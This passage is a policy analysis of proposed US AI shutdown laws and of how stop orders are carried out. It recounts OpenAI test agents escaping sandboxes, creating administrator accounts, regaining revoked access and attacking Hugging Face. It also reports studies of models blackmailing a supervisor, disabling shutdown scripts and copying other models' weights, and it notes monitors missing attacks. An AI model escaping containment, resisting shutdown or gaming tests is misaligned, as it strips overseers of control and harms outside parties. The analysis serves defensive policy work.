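The Kill Switch Act has two financial tests. The computing power used to develop a system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that offers the system to outsiders must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

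The revenue test is ambiguous. If "such technology" means all the expensive AI systems that a company offers, the leading developers meet the test easily. If it means the particular system, a new model can never meet it, because it earned nothing the year before. On this reading, the power would not have covered Claude Fable 5 until January 2027. Counting revenue from all of a developer's AI products would remove the ambiguity.

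Cost is also an unreliable measure of danger, as DeepSeek showed by training a leading model cheaply. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to update its definitions within 90 days and then every year. The Secretary would have to consider what systems can do, how developers make the weights available and the burden on small businesses.

The emergency power in the original FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that also meet financial thresholds. For example, only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million must have an annual audit. Exempting small companies from paperwork but not from emergency orders makes sense, because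 a company's lack of revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous.

However, the under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The Kill Switch Act's flexible definitions handle this better, but they also let officials extend their own power. A drafter could let officials raise or lower the thresholds and require Congress to approve any change that would cover more companies.

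The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act also differ on open-weight models. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it, and in any case could not shut down copies that others had downloaded. The FRONTIER Act covers development as well as release, so the Secretary could stop a dangerous open-weight model before its developer published it.

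### What has to happen first

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
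- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from whatever is monitoring it or could shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives examples, such as changing safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires someone to have been harmed, so officials could often respond to a warning sign. But the second kind is also the most likely to cover criminals who trick a model into helping them, so if somebody found a way to get weapons instructions from a model, the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. Based on the public facts, the bill probably would not have covered the jailbreak that led to the June order.

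The fourth kind is much too broad. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that secretly alters a test so that its faulty program passes, because the assistant is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The Secretary could respond to that as a loss of control. The main protection is that the response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A drafter could narrow this trigger by requiring the conduct to create a serious danger to people outside the company.

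Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can instead act before the harm occurs. The Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The thresholds for harm are higher than in the Kill Switch Act.

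The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This describes when the risk exists, not when the disaster would happen, so a model that creates some risk today of a disaster in ten years could qualify. If Congress wants an emergency power, it should require that either the harm or the last chance to prevent it be near.

The bill also disregards risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, whose main defence in June was that competing models could do the same thing as Fable 5. Not counting other AI models makes some sense, because otherwise every developer could point to the others and none would have to act. But it also lets officials stop one model while identical help remains available elsewhere, so they should at least have to explain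 in the order why it does not cover the others.

### The gap for tests and unreleased models

The Kill Switch Act appears not to cover the best-known loss of control so far, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, though many people took the attack to be the reason for the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions the attack as background, alongside the June export controls.

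The bill covers the four kinds of incident only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The agents broke out during an internal evaluation. The bill also covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI had not released the model involved.

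Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in one. That reading is reasonable, but the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase. They could also argue that the agents had not pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI said the evaluation prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, and they did, though against a real target. Thierer made a similar point to Reason, saying that the system did what someone had directed it to do.

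The law should exclude tests, because developers deliberately try to make models deceive them or resist shutdown in order to discover such behaviour before release. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, the companies that tested most carefully would face the most orders. The exclusion should cover behaviour that stays inside the test environment, and end when the system affects anyone outside it.

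The original FRONTIER Act comes closer to this. Its list of reportable incidents includes loss of control without exception, and deception unless the developer designed an evaluation to bring it out. Its emergency power also covers internal use, even of models the developer never sells. The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Hashim and colleagues say it would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

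### Acting on an uncertain warning

However well Congress words the trigger, officials will usually have to act before they are sure. Some simple arithmetic shows how often they might be wrong. Suppose they examine 1,000 cases, of which 10 are truly dangerous. Their test catches 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 dangerous cases and about 50 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged case is dangerous is

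$$\frac{0.90 \times 10}{0.90 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9}{58.5} \approx 0.15$$

A test that sounds very accurate would be right only about 15% of the time when it raised an alarm. Most of the alarms are false because harmless cases are 99 times as common as dangerous ones. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real error rates of tests for dangerous AI.)

The alarm is still informative, because a flag raises the chance that a given case is dangerous from 1% to 15%. Whether 15% justifies a shutdown depends on the stakes. Shutting down every flagged model would prevent 9 disasters but cause about 50 needless shutdowns. That policy is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a needless shutdown. A model that seems to be copying itself across the internet would easily meet that condition, but a narrow jailbreak that lets users find minor software flaws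 might not.

Starting with a milder step lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose that switching off one dangerous capability costs a tenth as much as a full shutdown and prevents half as much harm. Acting on every flag is then worthwhile if a disaster costs more than 1.1 times as much as a needless full shutdown, compared with 5.5 times if the response is a full shutdown. The milder step also gives officials time to check the flag. But it is a poor choice if it leaves the dangerous behaviour running, or if the harm would spread before officials finished checking.

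A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal. If officials apply it only to the flagged cases, about 8 dangerous and 2.5 harmless cases remain, so a case that fails both tests is dangerous about 77% of the time. However, the two tests together miss nearly 2 of the 10 dangerous cases, compared with 1 for the first test alone.

The improvement also depends on the tests making different mistakes. Having another agency reread the same company's report would add little, but having an independent team try to reproduce the result could add a lot.

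If officials examine a model only after a specific incident, more of the cases they see will be dangerous. With 100 dangerous cases in 1,000, the same single test would be right 67% of the time. This is the main advantage of the Kill Switch Act's requirement that an incident has already happened, but it also means officials may act too late.

Real tests may also get worse as models improve. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models were becoming harder to oversee and their behavior harder to understand. A model that behaved well only during tests could sharply lower the 90% detection rate without increasing the number of alarms.

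### Who has to prove what

Judging by these numbers, a law should demand less evidence for a short, mild order than for a long, severe one. The Kill Switch Act applies a single standard, under which the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who has to supply it. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence.

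Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a provisional order. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must also apply them to the case. At a hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

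This is much fairer to the developer, but "adequate" is vague, and only a risk has to be proved. Adequate evidence of a 15% chance of disaster might be enough, since 15% is surely a material risk. A drafter who wanted a final order to require more than one positive test would have to say so, for instance by requiring a second, independent test wherever time allows.

The duty to hand over all the information may create a different problem, because the hearing provision has no exception for classified material. Officials who learned of a danger from a spy might have to choose between revealing the source and letting the order lapse. Letting a security-cleared representative of the developer see the evidence would be better than hiding it from the developer altogether.

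The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Putting this burden on the developer is easier to justify before release than afterwards, because nobody depends on the model yet. A mistaken delay mostly harms the developer and people who would have used the model, while a mistaken order against a widely used model also harms customers who have built their work around it.

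A deadline can also determine who bears the burden when officials do nothing. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company loses its appeal if the Secretary fails to answer its petition within five days.

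The first rule prevents a slow or understaffed agency from accidentally blocking the industry, and the second prevents a dangerous model from returning because somebody missed a deadline. For an emergency order, a better compromise might be to extend the restriction by a few days and automatically send the case to a judge.

### Matching the remedy to the danger

In June the government had no clear means of ordering a repair. Rasser proposes a graded response, with four levels of danger and a remedy for each:

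- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer must fix the weakness and monitor use of the model.
- If the model would give moderate help to people who want to misuse it, the developer may offer it only under conditions, with narrower access and better records of use.
- If the model has a highly dangerous capability and users can get past the safeguards, the government restricts it temporarily, controls who has access and requires the developer to reduce the danger.
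- If there is an acute threat to national security, the government issues an emergency order, reviews the case in secret and brings in other agencies.

Rasser would give the new agency 72 hours to check a claim of a credible and acute threat. It could then issue a temporary order requiring the developer to reduce the danger. An independent evaluator would test the finding, and the agency would have to publish or record a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

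In the 72-hour review, officials would check whether one specific claim is true and leave a full evaluation for later. Three days is still a long time if a model is already attacking hospitals, so a statute should let officials impose a narrow restriction, such as blocking one type of request, while they check. Rasser's scheme would also work badly for a developer that had never submitted a model for testing, because the agency would have no earlier results for comparison.

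Grading assumes officials know roughly how dangerous a model is, but at the start they may not. They could begin with the mildest remedy that would contain the worst plausible harm, then switch to a stricter or milder one as evidence arrives. That might mean a patch for a model that leaks mildly useful hacking advice, but if a model could be helping someone make a biological weapon, it might mean cutting off the whole service first and restoring the harmless parts later.

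Both July bills would allow measures short of a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The emergency power would allow any proportionate measure.

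The FRONTIER Act's emergency section lets the Secretary limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels, or lift it for models with specified safeguards, though it does not mention proportionality. The order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger and what would lead the Secretary to withdraw the order. In June, officials could have used these provisions to ban one kind of hacking request until Anthropic's new classifier was ready. To prevent evasion, an order against one model would also cover modified versions and later models that a developer had trained largely on that model's answers.

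### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, so it could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request does not suspend the order. The company may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives customers no explicit right to challenge an order.

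The FRONTIER Act sets stricter time limits. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding on current facts. A developer can also ask for the order to be withdrawn, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The FRONTIER Act's weakness is that developers must wait for judicial review. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, which an official chosen by the Secretary may conduct, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. Until there is a final order, no court may review the provisional order unless someone claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June shutdown kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, so a similar shutdown under the Act could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

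Emergency orders need to take effect before a court has ruled, but that doesn't require keeping courts out for 45 days. A judge could hold a short hearing within a week or so while the order stayed in force. This would be particularly useful if officials had acted without warning the developer, which the bill allows when the danger is too urgent for a warning. It would also discourage officials from issuing a series of doubtful provisional orders on slightly different facts.

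An order also needs penalties strong enough to deter companies from ignoring it. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order, ten times its limit for other violations. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it could pay the fine with a fifth of its revenue and keep the model running. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is only $10 million a day, but anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably take more seriously. Both bills also let the government go to court, and under the FRONTIER Act a judge who found a violation would have to order compliance.

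### Objections to giving anyone the switch

Thierer predicted that companies would stop competing on safety. Thierer also told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. Thierer raises free speech concerns as well. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of fears that it would harm free speech and create a single point of failure.

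Thierer is probably right that a cabinet secretary will rarely stop an attack in progress, since an AI agent can do a lot of damage before anyone can brief the secretary. But the Kill Switch Act also requires companies to build and maintain the means to stop their own systems, which they can use without waiting for a government order. The government's order matters more when a company wants to switch a model back on too soon after an attack, or refuses to act at all.

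Rasser responds to the complaint that safety rules would hold American companies back by arguing that official approval can be a selling point. It was for cloud computing, where FedRAMP, a standard security authorisation, helped government agencies adopt the technology. A trusted American review might similarly persuade foreign buyers to choose American models. This is plausible for governments and banks, but less so for a small company that mainly wants the cheapest model.

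The danger of abuse is harder to answer, because it depends on what the new law does to older powers. Supporters can say that the government can already restrict models, as the June order showed, and that a statute would add deadlines and court review. This is a good reply for the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed this procedure. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as a foreign military threat, so the clause would be stronger if it covered any restriction based on what a model can do.

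The reply fails for the Kill Switch Act because the bill has no exclusivity clause. An administration could choose between the new power and the old ones, and would presumably choose whichever had fewer safeguards. Thierer's objection is a strong reason to add an exclusivity clause before passing the bill.

Lawyers also warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified (Frazier and Klaassen, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). The published bills answer some of this by naming an official and listing the events or risks that permit an order, which is more than the export control law did.

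But the complaint is correct about several details. The Kill Switch Act lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate actions without explaining what the second adds. A company would not know whether it had to delete stored copies, although another clause requires it to preserve the weights. The Act's loss-of-control trigger could also cover anything from a coding assistant that cheats to an attack on a power station.

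Passing both July bills would make it even harder to settle who decides. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that seemed to allow such an order unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might then have the power to stop a model after a minor incident but not after one that pointed to an imminent catastrophe, which only Commerce could address. The two departments could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing over which kind of incident they faced, though one added sentence in either bill could prevent this.

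Even under a clear statute, someone would still have to carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The Kill Switch Act goes further than most by requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to shut a system down and allowing inspectors to verify that they have complied, but the shutdown standards it would publish are voluntary.

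## Carrying out a stop order on a running model

Carrying out a stop order on a frontier model takes several steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a frontier model runs on many computers at once. The same model may also serve the public, the developer's own staff, a test team and the customers of a partner's cloud. A developer that misses a step may report that the model is off while a copy is still running.

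### From the order to a stopped model

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to carry out most of the steps below, according to Anadolu Agency. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use accounts and tools.

| Step | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find every deployment | Tells the developer what it has to stop | A forgotten test version or a partner's server keeps running |
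| Refuse new requests | Prevents new tasks from starting | Agents carry on with the tasks they already have |
| Withdraw agents' credentials | Locks agents out of the systems they act on | Agents may hold credentials that nobody knows about |
| Disable a capability | Removes one dangerous function and leaves the rest | The danger may come from another function |
| Cut computing power | Slows or ends the model, whatever it is doing | Other services on the same machines stop too |
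| Return to an earlier model | Restores service for people who depend on it | The earlier model may have the same fault |
| Preserve weights and logs | Lets investigators work out what happened | A thief may steal the weights, or an agent may have altered the logs |
| Confirm the stop | Gives the authority a reason to believe it | The developer checks only the places it already knew about |

The developer has to choose an order for these steps. Switching the machines off immediately can erase data held only in temporary memory, which investigators may need. Copying that memory first gives the agents more time to act. A sensible compromise is to disconnect the machines from the network, copy their memory, and then switch them off.

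Withdrawing credentials is especially important because an agent does most of its harm through other people's systems. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product knows about. A credential that expires after an hour limits the damage even if everyone forgets to revoke it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving software agents such short-lived credentials and as little access as possible.

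Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model predates the fault. Some faults develop gradually during training, so the previous version may have a milder form of the same problem. Before moving customers to the older model, a developer would need to test it for the behaviour that led to the stop order.

The bill would let officials check that a model has stopped through audits, operating data and site inspections. Inspectors would need their own list of where the model runs, because a developer's list of stopped machines would not include any that the developer forgot.

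### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented attempt to stop misbehaving agents took place inside OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It tested an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had announced in June, and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

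OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, computers isolated from the outside world. They got out and attacked other companies' systems to look for the answers to the test. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the independent review reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

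The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The people who later led the incident response did not grasp its significance |
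| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared server | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents reached the internet again within about a day | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them on its own systems |
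| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about an attack on OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack | It told Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reported the research model's whole family shut down, then found another version | It stopped that version on 29 July |

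Hugging Face noticed the attack first, using AI to sort real warnings from routine activity in its security records. OpenAI's alarm came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned a different target. The companies connected their investigations only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

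By then, the agents had had unauthorised internet access for eleven and a half days since the restart, and nearly eight weeks had passed since the first signs in May. During that period, on 27 June, staff found that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. With this information, staff could have stopped the test, but they decided not to. When the server failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

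The restart was arguably a worse mistake than the slow stop. OpenAI had cut off the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness it knew about, but it resumed the same kind of test without understanding what the agents had been doing. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A cautious company would require more evidence to restart a run than to stop one, since mistakenly pausing an internal test does little harm.

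The agents kept working after the alarm on 19 July. By the time staff began stopping the test, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account more than seven hours after they began the stop. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that its responders had no comparable tools in July.

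The version that OpenAI missed until 29 July was receiving little traffic. It is a good example of why finding every deployment is hard even for a company stopping its own model on its own machines. A government order would probably have to reach versions that outside partners run as well. (Copies of the weights in other people's hands are a separate problem.)

An authority might not need to stop every version of a model, however. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. If that is right, an order could have stopped only the tests with reduced safeguards and left the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol running. But the result comes from OpenAI's own experiment, so officials would want someone else to repeat it before they relied on it.

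Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore covers neither the missed warnings in May and June nor the shutdown itself. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was advising OpenAI. The account is still fairly credible, because a company trying to look good would be unlikely to invent the decision of 27 June.

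OpenAI also stopped a model with less trouble that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company described pausing another unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### Stopping a model does not undo its actions

After Hugging Face stopped the agents, it still had to repair the damage. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and advised users to replace theirs. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

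Agents can also use what other agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this. A stop order should therefore also cover cleaning up the accounts, keys and programs that the model has created.

Some harm can't be undone. The agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The companies can delete the copies they know of, but they can't be certain that nobody else got a copy before then.

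Good records make the repair much faster. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A public authority that expects to investigate such attacks should find a suitable model in advance that won't block these requests, and should avoid depending on the developer under investigation.

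### How many actions happen before the stop

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a minute. Its developer needs 30 minutes to detect a problem, 60 to decide what to do and 10 to carry out the stop. Before it stops, the agent takes

$$1{,}000 \times (30 + 60 + 10) = 100{,}000$$

actions. Different measures shorten different parts of the delay. The improvements below are illustrative.

| Change | Minutes until the stop | Actions taken |
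|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,000 |
| Better automated monitoring cuts detection to 5 minutes | 75 | 75,000 |
| A rule agreed in advance cuts the decision to 10 minutes | 50 | 50,000 |
| Drills cut execution to 5 minutes | 95 | 95,000 |
| All three | 20 | 20,000 |
| An alarm automatically slows the agent to 100 actions a minute | 100 | 37,000 |

Slowing the agent reduces the number of actions it takes before the stop more than any other single change, even though the stop comes no sooner. The slowdown can begin before anyone decides whether the alarm is real, and it would be easier to reverse than a shutdown if the alarm proved false. But the number of actions is only a rough guide to harm. If an agent does most of its damage in the first minute, slowing it for the next hour would help very little.

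The July agents were much slower than the one in the example. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and the stop began on 19 July, but 98% of that time had passed before the alarm. A faster shutdown would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face, whereas earlier detection or a different decision in June would have helped.

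OpenAI has changed its rules for both. Its monitors read models' chains of thought and should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the test continue when the danger was unclear, but the new rule makes pausing the default. An activity could still run for an hour before anyone paused it, long enough for the agent in the example to take 60,000 actions. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

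OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI now knows what behaviour to look for. Misbehaviour that nobody has seen before would be harder to detect.

Anthropic reports that in tests connected with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, its automated monitoring missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the others every time. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, the monitor would have caught nearly every attack at least once. Running the same monitor again would therefore do little to catch the half it missed every time.

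False alarms will sometimes trigger automatic stops. A mistaken stop does little harm in an internal test, so it makes sense to automate those stops early and to be more careful with public services, especially where customers have no fallback.

Government officials could not realistically take part in most decisions on this timescale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, argue that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. A law could instead require developers to pause by default when they can't rule out a serious danger, to name the people who may order a pause, and to practise pausing. Officials would then have time to decide whether a model may restart, the decision that most needed an outside check in July.

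### Whether models resist shutdown

The steps so far assume that a model does nothing to prevent them. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving models a reason to expect a shutdown and the means to interfere with it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

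In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received notice that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

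Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction said that compliance should come first even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when it said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind went further and told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance disappeared, even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and gives little support to the idea that they had a general drive to survive. Thorstad adds that the maths study involved no serious harm, tested only one task, and found stubborn resistance mainly in one of the 13 models.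 He thinks the study falls far short of showing that a model would resist shutdown during a catastrophe.

Those are good reasons not to infer a survival instinct. For someone carrying out a stop order, however, the motive matters less than the behaviour. A disabled shutdown script fails whether the agent disabled it to survive or to finish a task, and nobody can write a perfect clarifying instruction in advance for every situation. In the July incident, the agents were apparently pursuing a test score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The agents still created extra accounts and regained access that OpenAI had cut off, which made them harder to stop.

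An experiment from 2026 tested whether models would protect one another. Researchers at two California universities, Berkeley and Santa Cruz, placed seven models in a fictional company, as Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports. Each model had to assess another model's work or manage the files containing its weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes interfered:

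- Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model.
- Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to the shutdown, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

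The highest figures come from the conditions that produced the most interference, and how models behave in a fictional company is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real one. The models are also several generations old. But unclear priorities may not explain these results so easily. Google DeepMind had reported in March that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied weights when the team ran it in the software that companies use to build agents.

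Song's team does not know why the models did this. Its suggestions include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad notion of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. The explanation matters for how developers should train the next models. Until it is known, they could avoid relying on one AI system to report on or shut down another, at least without a separate check. This conclusion is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use AI to monitor AI, though the experiment did not test their monitors.

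A shutdown mechanism also needs to be out of the model's reach. OpenAI now warns that companies should assume models may attack the control systems. If a developer can stop its agents only by logging in to the servers they are using, its control is weak, and a cloud provider that can cut off those servers through a separate network has a better one.

### The off switch as a target

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion column against the Kill Switch Act, begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, which the column treats as science fiction. After July the scenario seems less far-fetched, because OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts. But it is a better argument for having a separate way to cut off the servers than for having no switch.

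A more serious security objection to a mandatory switch is that people can attack it. A criminal or hostile state with stolen credentials or a convincing forged order could cut off everyone who depends on a model without finding any flaw in the model itself. A false order could also do more damage when the developer is able to shut down its service smoothly.

Supporters can reply that the bill creates no central switch. Each developer would keep control of its own systems and act on an order from Homeland Security, so an attacker who broke into the department's computers could not turn off a model directly. Developers can already withdraw their hosted models, as Anthropic did in June, so much of the shutdown mechanism an attacker might target exists without the law. But the law would make forged orders a new risk, because developers would expect urgent orders from officials and face large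 fines for ignoring them. Developers would need a way to confirm that an order was real, such as calling the department back on a number agreed beforehand.

This reply doesn't work for every kind of switch. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Whoever controlled the authorisations could stop many chips at once, and so could anyone who stole that control. The think tank accepts that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks.

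Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes a false order harder to issue, but it can also delay a real one. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of any one approver's credentials, and each approver is available in time 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the approval rules compare as follows.

| Who must approve | Chance that a false order succeeds | Chance that a real order gets through |
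|---|---|---|
| One named person | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three people | 14% | 99.9% |
| Both of two people | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring approval from any two of three people is better in both respects than relying on one person. As with backup shutdown routes, that advantage shrinks if the approvers share a weakness, such as a single login system. A developer could also let one person slow an agent down or order a brief pause, but require two people for a full shutdown.

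Regular drills can reveal weaknesses in the stop procedure before an attacker finds them. A useful drill would start with an unexpected stop order, sometimes a forged one, so that staff had to check whether it was genuine. If it was, they would stop a test version of the model and time each step, while somebody outside the team searched for copies they had missed. OpenAI plans to use its own models to keep testing whether agents can escape its sandboxes, but staff would still need separate practice at stopping agents.

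## Stopping training and containing copies

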